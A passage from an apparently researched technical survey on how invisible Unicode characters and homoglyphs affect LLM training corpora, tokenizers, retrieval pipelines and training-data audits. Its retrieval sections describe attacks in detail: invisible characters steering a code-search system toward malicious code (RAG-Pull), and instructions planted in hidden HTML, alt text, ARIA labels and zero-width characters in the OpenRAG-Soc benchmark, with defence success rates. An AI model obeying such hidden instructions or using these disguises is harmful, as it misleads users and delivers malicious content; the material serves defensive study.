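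*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil model, describes a narrower rule, which applies NFC and deletes a zero-width joiner only after a *pulli*, the dot that marks a consonant without a vowel. Tamil rarely merges consonants into one shape, so a joiner in this position usually has no effect. In Sinhala and Marathi, a joiner after the corresponding sign can change how a word looks, so the Tamil rule would damage text in those languages. The developers removed all joiners from one collection, Project Madurai. They also discarded text from old Tamil fonts that stored letters in display order. Those fonts accidentally created a mismatch between stored and displayed text, which some authors now create deliberately with misleading web fonts.

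These projects also handle accents differently. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) keeps all Romanian accents and other marks because they distinguish word forms. It only cleans up line breaks and trailing spaces. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene pipeline that repairs broken forms of č, š and ž, such as a c with a separate accent before it.

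*CorIL* (2025), on translation between Indian languages, converts accented letters to ASCII and removes any sentence with characters outside the valid Unicode range for its language. The zero-width joiner isn't in the Devanagari block, so this rule would delete correctly spelled Hindi sentences that contain it unless the developers had also allowed that character.

All these changes affect the stored text, but a program can instead clean a temporary copy. Rae and colleagues ignored punctuation and treated all white space alike when looking for near-duplicates, but kept both in the training text. The Devanagari study applied NFC and deleted joiners only for scoring, so that differences in encoding would not count as reading errors.

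Deduplicating before cleaning the text can also miss duplicates. *Mortgage Language Model* (2025) hashed each raw document to find exact duplicates before running ftfy. If two copies of a document differed only by a byte order mark at the start, the pipeline would keep both, and ftfy would then make them identical.

| Source | Changes to stored text | Changes only for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rae and colleagues (English) | none to characters in the corpus; NFKC in the tokenizer | white space unified and punctuation ignored to find near-duplicates |
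| Öhman and colleagues (Nordic languages, English) | non-printing characters removed, spaces unified, NFC | none described |
| Penedo and colleagues (many languages) | encoding repair with ftfy | none described |
| *Olmo 3* (English) | none in its web filters | none described |
| *Mortgage Language Model* (English) | ftfy, including control characters and NFC | none; hashes the raw text |
| *CorIL* (Indian languages) | accented letters to ASCII; some sentences deleted | none described |
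| Kaing and colleagues (Khmer, English) | invisible characters removed, then Khmer spelling rules | normalization, word splitting and removal of spaces before most scoring of Khmer output |
| *TF3-RO-50M* (Romanian) | line breaks and trailing spaces only | none described |
| *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (Slovene) | encoding repair; č, š and ž corrected | none described |
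| *MoganBert-TR* (Turkish) | NFC; control and format characters removed; spaces unified | none described |
| *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* | none | NFC and removal of joiners before scoring |
| *Agaram 2.5B* (Tamil) | NFC; joiners removed after a pulli | digits masked when counting repeated lines in one web collection |

None of these projects describes folding Cyrillic or Greek look-alikes into Latin letters.

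### Information lost through normalization

Rae and colleagues regretted using NFKC in Gopher's tokenizer because it turns 2⁵ into 25, so the model can neither read nor write exponents correctly. NFKC also changes the texts used to test the model. They recommended normalization that loses no information. The Turkish model's developers rejected NFKC for the same reason, since their corpus includes code and mathematics.

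In *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, Gorman and Pinter (2024) warn against another common step, decomposing letters and deleting every combining mark. This would also remove variation selectors, but it would badly damage text in many languages. In Greek, for example, νόμος ("law") and νομός ("county") differ only in the position of the accent. GreekBERT, a Greek language model, was trained on text without accents, and Gorman and Pinter suspect that this is why it does poorly at analysing word forms.

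Deleting the marks reduces the number of tokens. Meta's LLaMA tokenizer produced 62 tokens for a fully marked Arabic sentence and 28 for the same sentence without the marks. But most Arabic text already omits them, so the saving applies mainly to religious and teaching texts, whose authors included the marks deliberately.

Gorman and Pinter also report that the vocabulary of mT5, Google's multilingual model, lacks two characters that ordinary spelling needs: the zero-width non-joiner in Malayalam and Telugu, and the zero-width joiner in Marathi and Sinhala. They presume that an overzealous cleaning program removed both from the training data, but the tokenizer's own normalization rules could also be responsible.

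### Does a cleaner corpus make a better model?

Gorman and Pinter ran one of the few direct before-and-after tests, using Hindi text. They trained a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, on Hindi sentences in which the same word could have two encodings. For example, the last letter of the word for "flood" was sometimes a single code point and sometimes a plain letter plus a combining dot.

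The parser linked 87.09% of words to the correct word with the correct grammatical relation when it used the original text, and 87.38% when the training and test data were normalized with NFKC. Normalization therefore removed about 2% of the errors with almost no extra work.

NFKC separates the letter and the dot because Unicode excludes these Hindi letters from composition, although Gorman and Pinter say it joins them. The benefit comes from having one spelling instead of two, which NFC would also produce. The improvement is for one small parser, and the maintainers of the collection have since fixed the inconsistency.

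In the Khmer study, Kaing and colleagues tested how predictable a corpus becomes after cleaning. They trained a simple model to predict each character from the previous four and measured its *perplexity* on other text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character, so lower is better.

| Text | Original | Invisible characters removed | Khmer rules applied too |
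|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.08 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 5.51 | 5.14 | 5.12 |
| Translation dataset | 4.30 | 4.18 | 4.16 |
| Summarization dataset | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.45 |

Most of the improvement came from removing invisible characters. For Common Crawl, the drop from 4.31 to 4.10 is equivalent to a drop from about 2.11 to 2.04 bits per character. The Khmer rules added little, although they reduced the number of distinct words in the Common Crawl text by about 20,000.

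Lower perplexity on the cleaned test text doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned Khmer better. Cleaning deletes the invisible characters, some of which were hard to predict, and this makes the test easier even if the model predicts the visible letters no better than before. A fairer test would measure the model's loss only on the visible characters in both versions.

Some of the deleted characters were also useful. Khmer writers often put a zero-width space between words. Kaing and colleagues removed these spaces, then used a separate program to find the word boundaries. Without this program, the quality score for summaries fell from 26.23 to 18.07, while translation scores fell by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Word boundaries can evidently affect a Khmer model's performance a lot. Kaing and colleagues didn't test whether keeping the writers' own zero-width spaces, which are used inconsistently,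 would have helped.

The Khmer model outperformed mBART50, a multilingual model with almost three times as many parameters, on translation, summarization and headline generation. But the models differ in training data, vocabulary and size, so this comparison can't show the effect of cleaning.

No published experiment has compared otherwise identical large language models pretrained on the same corpus with and without its invisible characters, or with and without folding. The closest is Meister and colleagues' comparison of tokenizers, but it tested only NFC, which leaves both kinds of disguise in place.

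FineWeb2 shows that such an experiment is feasible. Its developers trained separate 1.46-billion-parameter models for nine languages to measure the effects of language identification, deduplication and filtering, and used 207 models just to compare filter settings. Their published comparisons don't isolate encoding repair. The nine languages include Hindi, Telugu and Thai, which use invisible characters in ordinary text, so the same set-up would suit a test of stripping them.

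Without such a test, we can't tell whether a few stray characters harm a model. Some exposure may even help. Mady and colleagues found that cleaning their detector's training data made it worse at handling disguised text, but the detector learns from labelled examples, so the result may not carry over to pretraining. A large model trained on noisy web text may learn that a broken word means the same as the intact one, but it may also learn to read hidden messages.

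### Tokens learned from junk

Unusual text can also affect the vocabulary, because developers train the tokenizer on a sample of text before they train the model. BPE keeps every token it creates, even if a later merge makes it nearly useless. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found many such tokens among those that had hardly ever appeared in models' training. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has a token for "TheNitrome", a fragment of the longer token "TheNitromeFan".

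The same process can leave tokens for parts of a character. A tag letter has four bytes, so BPE takes three merges to make it one token, and the first two create tokens that aren't complete characters. *Fishing for Magikarp* found many under-trained tokens of this kind, though not specifically from tag characters. Some tokenizers also include tokens for the byte values F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8.

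*Separate Before You Compress* (2026) reports that, in scripts that use joiners, ordinary BPE often gives isolated joiners their own vocabulary entries, and that models then put joiners in the wrong places. The paper's tokenizer builds words from whole syllables and produced no isolated-joiner tokens in a test on 1.5 million sentences. Each script needs its own syllable rules, and the test covered only Sinhala and Devanagari.

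Training the tokenizer on raw text and the model on cleaned text can create under-trained tokens. The vocabulary may then include tokens for characters that never appear in the model's training data. If a user later pastes in such a character, the model receives an embedding that training has hardly changed from its random starting values. Applying the same cleaning rules to both sets of text avoids this, but the model still needs a way to represent the deleted characters if users may enter them.

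### How common these characters are

There is no good public estimate of how many web pages contain invisible characters or misplaced homoglyphs, only figures for particular collections. In the Turkish project, 99% of the records from the Court of Cassation contained a no-break space, and one legislative text had 26 in a row. Kaing and colleagues describe invisible characters as frequent in Khmer text but give no percentage.

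Neither figure is a good measure of deliberate disguise, because web editors often insert no-break spaces automatically and zero-width spaces are normal in Khmer. The Common Crawl searches for hidden instructions don't measure it either, since they were for English phrases and not for unusual code points.

*Data interference* (2025) treats homoglyphs and emoji as sources of error in language research because they can distort word counts. Its procedure puts a space between a word and an emoji, then writes out the emoji's name in curly brackets so that ordinary text tools can read it. Deleting the zero-width joiners in a family emoji, by contrast, could split it into separate people.

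Counting unusual characters would take much less computing power than training a model, because a program only has to read the text once. The program should count them in both the raw HTML and the finished corpus, since extraction and repair may already have removed some. It should also report each language separately and check the text around each unusual character. Otherwise, millions of correctly spelled Persian words that contain invisible characters would look like attempts to hide something, while a few pages with long messages in tag characters would barely affect the total.

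## Cleaning text before retrieval

Language models often answer questions from documents outside their training data. A retrieval pipeline, or RAG system, searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025), in *Securing RAG*, describe the usual components, which work in roughly this order:

1. Parse: a *document loader* extracts text from web pages, PDFs and other files.
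2. Split: the pipeline cuts the text into passages, often a few hundred tokens long.
3. Index: it stores each passage in a searchable form.
4. Rank: when a user asks a question, it scores the passages against the question and picks the best few.
5. Answer: a language model writes an answer from the question and these passages.

Unusual characters can cause two problems. A disguised word can make the search miss a passage or rank it wrongly, so the model answers without the right text. Hidden text can also pass through every stage and reach the model, which may follow it as an instruction. Cleaning only the copy of the text used for search solves the first problem, but the model still receives the hidden text.

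### Keyword search

A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. BM25, a common ranking formula, adds up a score for every query word that occurs in a passage and gives rare words more weight:

weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. Simple Wikipedia had 224,219 articles when Boucher and colleagues tested Elasticsearch on it. In a collection of that size, a word that appears in 2,000 articles has a weight of 4.7, and a word that appears in only one has a weight of 11.9. A disguised word gets its own entry in the index, so a page gets no score for it when someone searches for the ordinary spelling. But a query with the same disguise matches a very rare word, which can push the disguised page to the top of the results.

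Both effects appeared in the test. Ordinary queries missed nearly all the altered pages, but queries altered the same way found them about as reliably as ordinary queries found ordinary pages. The exception was the zero-width space, for which the success rate of altered queries fell by 98 percentage points. Boucher and colleagues infer that Elasticsearch ignores this character in queries. However, Elasticsearch normally processes queries and pages with the same rules, and these probably treat a zero-width space as a word boundary. Text with a zero-width space between every letter would then become a series of one-letter words, which match nearly every other page altered this way.

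### Embedding search

Many pipelines search by meaning instead. An *embedding model* converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The pipeline converts the question in the same way and usually compares the two by cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This method doesn't need exact matches, but the vectors still depend on the tokens that the embedding model receives. Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025), in *RAG-Pull*, used invisible characters to make a code-search system return malicious code. They altered the programmer's question, the malicious code or both. An attacker could alter questions through a website that offers to improve people's prompts. The table shows how often the malicious code appeared among the top five results:

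| Collection | Question altered | Code altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java (239 questions) | 99.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Python Alpaca (256 questions) | 23.4% | 17.2% | 100% |
| Python CyberNative (424 samples, four malicious snippets) | 1.9% to 44.1% | 1.9% to 16.5% | 100% |

Altering the question generally worked better than altering only the malicious code because it made the question less similar to all the legitimate code. When the researchers altered both, they put the same invisible character at every other position in the question and in parts of the code, such as comments. These shared characters made the two vectors similar, whatever the texts meant.

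When two results match a question almost equally well, a few invisible characters can change which one ranks higher. In a separate test, each Java question had a safe answer and an almost identical vulnerable one. The unaltered question was closer to the safe code in about 80% of cases. After a search program inserted two or three well-chosen invisible characters into the question, the vulnerable code was closer in most cases. A stray character from copying would probably do less damage, because nobody has optimized its position.

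The malicious code appeared in the final answer less often than in the search results. For altered Java questions, the answering model reproduced the code in 62.8% of cases when it received one passage and 3.4% when it received three. An ordinary assistant might reproduce the code less often, because the prompt in this test described the retrieved code as fully trusted and told the model to combine all of it.

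Stambolic and colleagues tested only one embedding model. The attack works only if the tokenizer keeps invisible characters, and they note that many embedding models turn these characters into unknown tokens. They didn't test homoglyphs. Creo and Pudasaini found that homoglyphs moved texts into a separate region of a detector's vector space, which suggests that they would also make embedding search less accurate. But that detector wasn't trained for search, so the evidence is indirect.

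### Why queries and documents need the same cleaning

A pipeline should compare cleaned queries with cleaned passages, using the same rules for both. Suppose some pages spell a drug's name normally and others contain a disguised version. In a keyword index, the results depend on what the pipeline cleans:

| Text cleaned | Ordinary query finds disguised pages | Disguised query finds ordinary pages |
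|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no |
| Documents only | yes | no |
| Queries only | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes |

Cleaning only the queries or only the index can also break searches. If the index keeps the non-joiners in Persian words but the pipeline deletes them from queries, a correctly spelled query no longer matches a correctly spelled page. Deleting them from both restores the match but makes a few distinct words identical.

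When developers change the cleaning rules, they need to rebuild the index. Otherwise, new queries will be cleaned differently from the indexed text. Recording the rule version with the index makes such mismatches easier to detect.

If a search engine cleans a query silently, users don't learn that they copied a disguised word. Boucher and colleagues therefore suggest that search engines show a warning or highlight the suspicious characters in the search box. This would help someone who copied the name of a fraudulent drug from an advertisement, as long as correctly used joiners don't trigger the warning.

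### What document loaders add and lose

A search can't find text that the loader failed to extract. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested five popular loaders with 19 ways of manipulating Word, HTML and PDF files. The manipulation succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios and also worked on complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants. The scenarios targeted weaknesses, so the rate doesn't show how often loaders misread ordinary files.

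Office files cause similar problems even when every character is ordinary. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, put unique marker strings in many parts of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and checked which markers ten extraction tools returned. At least one tool returned text from 19 kinds of places that are hidden in the normal view, such as hidden slides and image descriptions. At least one omitted text from 12 kinds of places that are visible.

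Omissions can matter as much as hidden text. In one of Li's examples, the maximum safe pressure for a machine appears only in a page footer. Some tools skip footers, so a pipeline that uses one of these tools could retrieve the manual without the limit. Tools can also change visible text. When a spreadsheet stored 1,000,000 but displayed it as $1,000, six of the seven spreadsheet tools returned the stored number.

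These features are common in harmless files. In a sample of 2,229 real Office files, 7% of the Word documents contained hidden text and 56% had footers, while 71% of the presentations had speaker notes. Rejecting every file with them would remove much of a normal collection. Li's alternative, Prism, uses a file's formatting rules to work out what text it would display, and passes on only that text. This takes about half a millisecond per document, although unclear cases need slower software that draws the page.

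### OpenRAG-Soc

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, WWW 2026) tests how well cleaning stops hidden instructions in a complete pipeline. Its benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, contains 6,200 social-media-style pages. The instructions are planted in hidden HTML elements, off-screen text, image descriptions (alt text), screen-reader labels (ARIA) or zero-width characters.

The pipeline used keyword or embedding search and by default gave five passages to one of four models: Llama 3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-14B. Even in the undefended version, the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the passages. Guo and Wei then tested three defences:

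- HTML sanitizing removes or neutralizes hidden elements and risky attributes.
- Unicode cleaning applies NFKC and strips control characters.
- A citation rule requires the model to cite a passage for every sentence, and has it rewrite any sentence without a citation.

The table shows the share of queries for which the model followed the planted instruction:

| Location of the instruction | No defence | HTML sanitizing | Unicode cleaning | All three |
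|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

A pipeline that reads web pages needs both HTML sanitizing and Unicode cleaning, because HTML sanitizing hardly affected zero-width characters and Unicode cleaning hardly affected text hidden by HTML. Neither did much against ARIA labels, so the citation rule probably explains most of the improvement there. If the two cleaning steps together did only as well on each row as the better one did alone, the average would be about 10%, and the citation rule would account for the rest of the drop to 4.7%.

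An automatic detector decided whether a model had followed an instruction. Checked against human labels, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the replies where the model hadn't followed the instruction. That error rate is as high as the success rate with all three defences. But when people rescored a sample, the averages changed by at most 0.8 percentage points, so false alarms probably don't explain the main results. The published counts for the detector check add up to 1,400 replies, although the paper gives the total as 1,200.

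### What the cleaning cost

Guo and Wei also measured how the two cleaning steps affected searches on unaltered pages. Their main measure was MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank within the first ten results:

MRR@10 = average over all queries of (1 / rank of the first relevant passage)

With both cleaning steps, MRR@10 fell from 0.462 to 0.450. This metric averages a score for each query, which is 1 if the first result is relevant, 0.5 if the first relevant result is second, and 0 if none of the ten is relevant. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. HTML sanitizing may cause much of this loss, because it can remove useful text as well as instructions, but Guo and Wei don't report separate figures for the two steps.

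Unicode cleaning added 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of 1,005 milliseconds, just under 0.5%, while HTML sanitizing added 31 milliseconds. These times may not hold for every language. At least one of the embedding models was made for English, so the results are weak evidence about Persian or Hindi, where stripping invisible characters can damage correctly spelled words.

### Real pages and adaptive attacks

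Guo and Wei repeated the test on 2,350 real blog posts, product documents and forum pages. They used the original instructions and then a set of *adaptive* ones, written to be harder to stop:

| Defence | Original instructions | Adaptive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Unicode cleaning | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| HTML sanitizing | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All three | 4.3% | 5.4% |

The defences ranked in the same order as on the artificial pages, which suggests that the main result doesn't depend on those pages. But the researchers planted these instructions too, so the percentages don't show how often real websites attack retrieval systems. They also left testing against attackers who know the pipeline's exact prompt to future work. The four answering models are much older than the leading models of late 2026, on which the attacks may succeed at different rates.

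### Homoglyphs and the limits of the evidence

Guo and Wei's treatment of homoglyphs is the weakest part of their study. NFKC leaves a Cyrillic а in place and control stripping doesn't affect letters, yet they describe the combination as a defence against homoglyphs as well as zero-width characters.

A pipeline needs a folding table to convert lookalike letters from other scripts back to the letters they imitate. A mixed-script detector can only flag them. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of watermarks, found that such detectors never flagged compatibility variants such as fullwidth letters, which NFKC does convert.

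OpenRAG-Soc has no separate success rate for homoglyphs. Guo and Wei classify 31% of the attacks that still worked after the defences as using zero-width characters or look-alikes inside code samples. They suggest that code formatting protected these characters from cleaning, but some may instead have survived because NFKC never changes them. The benchmark therefore supports stripping zero-width characters but isn't evidence that NFKC handles homoglyphs.

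Even the zero-width result is hard to explain fully, because the paper doesn't describe how these characters carried the instructions. If they encoded whole messages, a success rate of 23.2% is surprisingly high, since Graves found that models almost never followed such messages without hints or tools. If they only separated the letters of an English sentence, stripping them would make the instruction easier to read. A few published examples of the stored code points would show which method was used.

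The test also provides little evidence about how zero-width characters affect embedding search. Two of its embedding models, E5 and BGE, are based on BERT, whose tokenizer probably discards these characters before the model calculates a vector. The model in *RAG-Pull* kept them and was vulnerable.

### Linking citations to the original text

Cleaning changes the positions of characters, which causes trouble when an answer cites its source. The pipeline finds a passage in the cleaned text, but the user wants to see it on the original page. It therefore needs a map that records where each cleaned character came from. Here are two examples, counting positions from zero:

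| Original code points | Cleaned text | Original position of each cleaned character |
|---|---|---|
| p, U+200B, a, y | pay | 0, 2, 3 |
| o, ﬃ, c, e | office | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The map lets a program highlight the whole disguised word and show the invisible character that cleaning removed. Without it, a program that highlighted the word's first three code points would mark only "pa", and one that checks quotations would fail to find "pay" in the original and might wrongly reject a correct citation.

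Guo and Wei's citation rule links each sentence of an answer to a retrieved passage, but they don't describe a map from the cleaned passage to the original page. For PDFs and slides, the map must also include the text's position on the page, because a loader may return words in a different order than a reader sees them.

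## Auditing training data: duplicates, contamination and hidden marks

An audit of training data tries to find out which texts a model learned from. A developer, or a researcher studying an open corpus, can search the corpus. Authors and publishers usually can't, because most AI companies keep their training data secret, so they have to look for traces in the model's output. Invisible characters and homoglyphs make corpus searches less reliable, but authors can also add them to a text to make its use in training easier to detect.

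### Exact matches in a corpus

The fastest test for duplicates compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of whole texts. If a copy of a 5,000-word article has one zero-width space inside the word *pay*, its hash differs from the original's, and the two hashes don't show that the other 4,999 words are the same.

Phrase searches have the same problem. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made about 46 terabytes of text searchable, including the Pile and three snapshots of Common Crawl. Its index stores raw UTF-8 bytes, so a search for *pay* misses every disguised copy of the word.

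Searching for every disguised version of a phrase isn't practical. A 50-character phrase has 49 gaps between characters, so inserting one of the 130 invisible characters that Li and colleagues tested can produce 6,370 different strings. Inserting two can produce more than 20 million. But an auditor with a byte index can easily count the invisible characters themselves, for example by searching for the bytes of a zero-width space.

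Programs that linguists use to analyze corpora also differ in how they split text into words. *Data interference* tested three of them on a sentence with emoji and styled letters. A person would count eight words in it, but AntConc counted nine, and LancsBox X and Sketch Engine each counted 13. Sketch Engine converts most styled letters to plain ones, but the other two don't, so the same search can give different results. AntConc drops the zero-width joiner and splits the emoji that contain it, while the other two sometimes count the joiner as a word.

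*A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022) found similar differences among plagiarism checkers. Oxsico changed homoglyphs back to the original letters before comparing texts. Copyleaks and StrikePlagiarism highlighted the homoglyphs but still reported less similarity, and most of the others reported no similarity.

### Leaked test questions

Developers also search training data for questions from the tests they use to evaluate models, because a model that has seen a question may answer it from memory. Xu and colleagues' check cuts each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculates

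η = pieces found in the corpus / all pieces of the question

A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or above. Of 24 popular tests, 12 had a notable share of leaked questions, and the share reached 40% for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

A few invisible characters can change an audit's result. Suppose a question of 20 five-letter words gives 12 pieces. If the copy in the corpus has a zero-width space in the middle of its tenth word, eight pieces no longer match, and η falls from 100% to 33%. Two such characters, in the middle of the eighth and twelfth words, reduce η to zero. The model may still learn the answer from this copy, because most of the words keep their usual tokens. The audit would then classify the question as clean even though the model's score on it was inflated.

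Another common check looks for 13 consecutive words that appear in both the test and the corpus. A 25-word question has 13 such sequences, and all of them contain the 13th word, so one invisible character in that word can prevent every match. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) and *MixtureVitae* (2025) both convert text to NFKC before this check. NFKC leaves zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes in place, and neither paper lists a step for removing or replacing them. However, a rule that removes punctuation may also remove some invisible characters, depending on its implementation.

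Unintended differences can also hide leaks. Scholars of ancient Egyptian put uncertain words in square brackets, so the same German translation may contain "Werde" in one place and "[Werde]" in another. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) therefore applied NFC, lowercased the text and removed punctuation before searching 15,842 training sentences for test sentences.

Developers can leak test data into training data in disguised form while building a dataset. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a safety filter trained partly on deliberately obfuscated text, reports that 27.1% of a Russian test set for prompt injection overlapped with the training data. The true overlap may be higher, because the developers also generated obfuscated examples from some rows of the test's source. They warn that their search, which compares sequences of words, can't detect text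 altered in this way.

Searching for shorter pieces makes a check harder to evade but produces more false matches. The same project's earlier filter compared four-character sequences and removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training rows, so the developers replaced it with one that compares three-word sequences.

### Near-duplicates

Many pipelines also look for texts that are almost the same, usually with MinHash, which *RETSim* (2023) calls the most widely used method of the past two decades. MinHash estimates the *Jaccard similarity* of two texts:

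J = sequences found in both texts / different sequences found in either text

A text of 500 words has 496 overlapping sequences of five words. If a copy has ten altered words, spaced well apart, each changes five sequences. The two texts then share 446 sequences and contain 546 distinct sequences in total, so their Jaccard similarity, J, is 446/546, or about 0.82.

FineWeb, the English web corpus from Hugging Face, aims to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. It computes 112 hash values for each document, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight values agree in any group. Each value agrees with probability J, so

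chance of a match = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

For a 500-word text with no repeated sequences, this gives:

| Altered words | Sequences changed | Jaccard similarity | Chance that FineWeb's settings find the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.82 | 95% |
| 15 | 75 | 0.74 | 72% |
| 25 | 125 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 50 | 250 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| 100 (every fifth word) | 496 | 0 | 0% |

MinHash can handle the few stray characters that copying leaves behind, but not systematic disguise. Altering every fifth word leaves four-fifths of the words intact but changes every sequence of five words.

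Invisible characters also disrupt duplicate detection that compares characters instead of words. Shill and Nandi compared texts by their three-character sequences and found that inserting a zero-width space at every other character reduced similarity to the original to 0.000. Cleaning the text raised it to 0.999. *RETSim* instead uses a small model trained to give near-duplicates similar vectors despite typing errors and changed words, but this requires running the model on every text.

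*Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for scanned books that heavily normalizes each page, but only in a temporary copy used for comparison. Removing invisible characters and folding lookalike characters in such a copy as well would reveal disguised duplicates without changing the corpus.

### Hidden patterns in copied text

Outsiders can sometimes prove copying without seeing a company's files, if the copy is public. Genius, a song lyrics website, did this by mixing straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics so that, read as the dots and dashes of Morse code, they spelled "red handed". In 2019 Genius said it had found this pattern in more than 100 lyrics shown in Google's search results. The pattern has 22 dots and dashes, so if each apostrophe were equally likely to be either kind, the chance of this exact sequence would be about one in four million.

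Genius also replaced the 15th, 16th, 19th and 25th spaces in a lyric with U+2005, a slightly different space character. If these are read as Morse dashes and ordinary spaces as dots, the 15th to 28th spaces spell "genius". Cleaning can remove both this mark and the one in the apostrophes. NFKC converts U+2005 to an ordinary space but leaves curly apostrophes alone, while ftfy straightens the apostrophes by default.

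Genius sued Google and its lyrics supplier, LyricFind, but US courts dismissed the case because of copyright law, not weak evidence of copying. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the courts held that federal copyright law ruled out its other claims.

Unusual characters aren't always deliberate marks. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* gives the example of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, whose long answers contained narrow no-break spaces (U+202F). Rumi, an education company, reported these spaces in April 2025. People took these for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. Genius had chosen its pattern in advance, so an accidental match was very unlikely, whereas nobody outside OpenAI had a pattern to compare the no-break spaces with.

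### Why a model needs a different test

A model doesn't display its training texts, so authors have to infer from its behaviour whether their work was used. The usual method, *membership inference*, checks whether the model predicts a text unusually well. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can't serve as proof because nobody can work out its false-positive rate. To do that, someone would have to retrain the same model without the text and measure how well it then predicts the text.

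Substitutes for this comparison have flaws. An author could test newer articles that the model can't have seen, but these mention later events and may be harder to predict for that reason alone. Unpublished drafts don't work either, because the model can learn details of the published version from other web pages. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list, a model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign it a higher probability than the unused names, because so many other pages mention it.

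Zhang and colleagues show that random choice can solve the problem. Before publishing, the author draws one mark at random from K candidates and adds it to the text. Later, the author ranks all K candidates by how familiar they seem to the model, and claims that the model used the text only if the published mark is among the top k. At most k candidates can be in the top k, whatever else the model has learned. If the model never saw the mark, the chance that the random draw picked one of them is therefore at most

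false-positive rate ≤ k / K

With 100 candidates and k = 1, the author makes a false claim at most 1% of the time. The proof requires that publishing the mark doesn't affect other texts in the training data. A meaningless mark that readers can't see is unlikely to inspire new writing, but people who copy the article may copy the mark with it. A positive result therefore shows that the model learned from marked text, but not that the developer took it from the author's website.

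### Marks made from homoglyphs

Wei and colleagues built such a test from 28 letters that have close look-alikes. In the simpler version, the owner makes a secret random choice for each letter, to replace it everywhere in the collection or leave it alone. This gives 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible patterns. The test has three steps:

1. The owner publishes the collection with one randomly chosen pattern.
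2. The owner later measures the model's *loss* on the published version, which is the same as its log-perplexity, so lower values mean better predictions.
3. The owner applies many unused patterns to the same text and measures the loss on each.

A model that has never seen the collection has no reason to prefer the published pattern. If only one in 100 unused patterns gets a lower loss, the *p-value*, or the chance of such a good result without training on the collection, is about 0.01. The researchers also report how far the published version's loss is from the average of the unused ones:

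Z = (loss with published pattern − average loss with unused patterns) / standard deviation of those losses

A Z of −2 is roughly the usual limit for statistical significance, and more negative values are stronger evidence.

In a second version, the owner randomly chooses which letters to replace with look-alikes separately for each different word. The letters a and e in "have" both have look-alikes, so the word has four possible spellings, and the owner uses the same one wherever it occurs. A set of 256 documents contained about 118,000 different words with an average of 2.5 replaceable letters each, which gives roughly 295,000 random choices instead of 28. In tests with small models trained on 100 million tokens, the word-level version produced the stronger signal, nearly as strong as the one from appending 20 random characters to each document.

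The marks weaken each other when several owners use the method. "Have" has only four spellings, so with enough marked collections, most or all of them will appear in the training data. The patterns an owner didn't publish are then no longer unfamiliar to the model, and the published one stands out less. Li and colleagues later tested the method with 50 marks in one training set and found Z values between about −0.1 and −0.6, far from significance. Random character strings didn't have this problem because so many are possible that different owners' strings hardly overlap.

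Wei and colleagues also studied BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect sequences that occurred at least 90 times in its training data. These sequences were hashes that programmers had posted on StackExchange. Hashes look random, so they resemble the random strings that an owner might add. One very long hash gave a Z of −10 after only 12 occurrences. The figure of 90 doesn't show how many homoglyph-marked documents would be needed for detection in a large model, because the homoglyph tests used much smaller models and homoglyph marks were generally weaker than random strings.

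The method also requires the model's probabilities for each token, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

### Invisible cues and replies

Li and colleagues (2026) designed their marks to need only the model's written answers. Each mark is a series of eight *syllables*, and each syllable consists of four invisible characters. The first five syllables are the *cue* and the last three are the *reply*. The method teaches a model to write the reply after it reads the cue:

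1. A trusted organisation gives the owner a set of marks. The owner picks one at random and records a commitment to it, so nobody can switch marks later.
2. The owner divides each document into parts. The first four cue syllables go into the odd-numbered parts. The last cue syllable and the three reply syllables go into the even-numbered ones. One syllable follows roughly every eighth word, and the series repeats.
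3. To test a model, the owner gives it an odd-numbered part and the start of the next part, up to the end of the cue.
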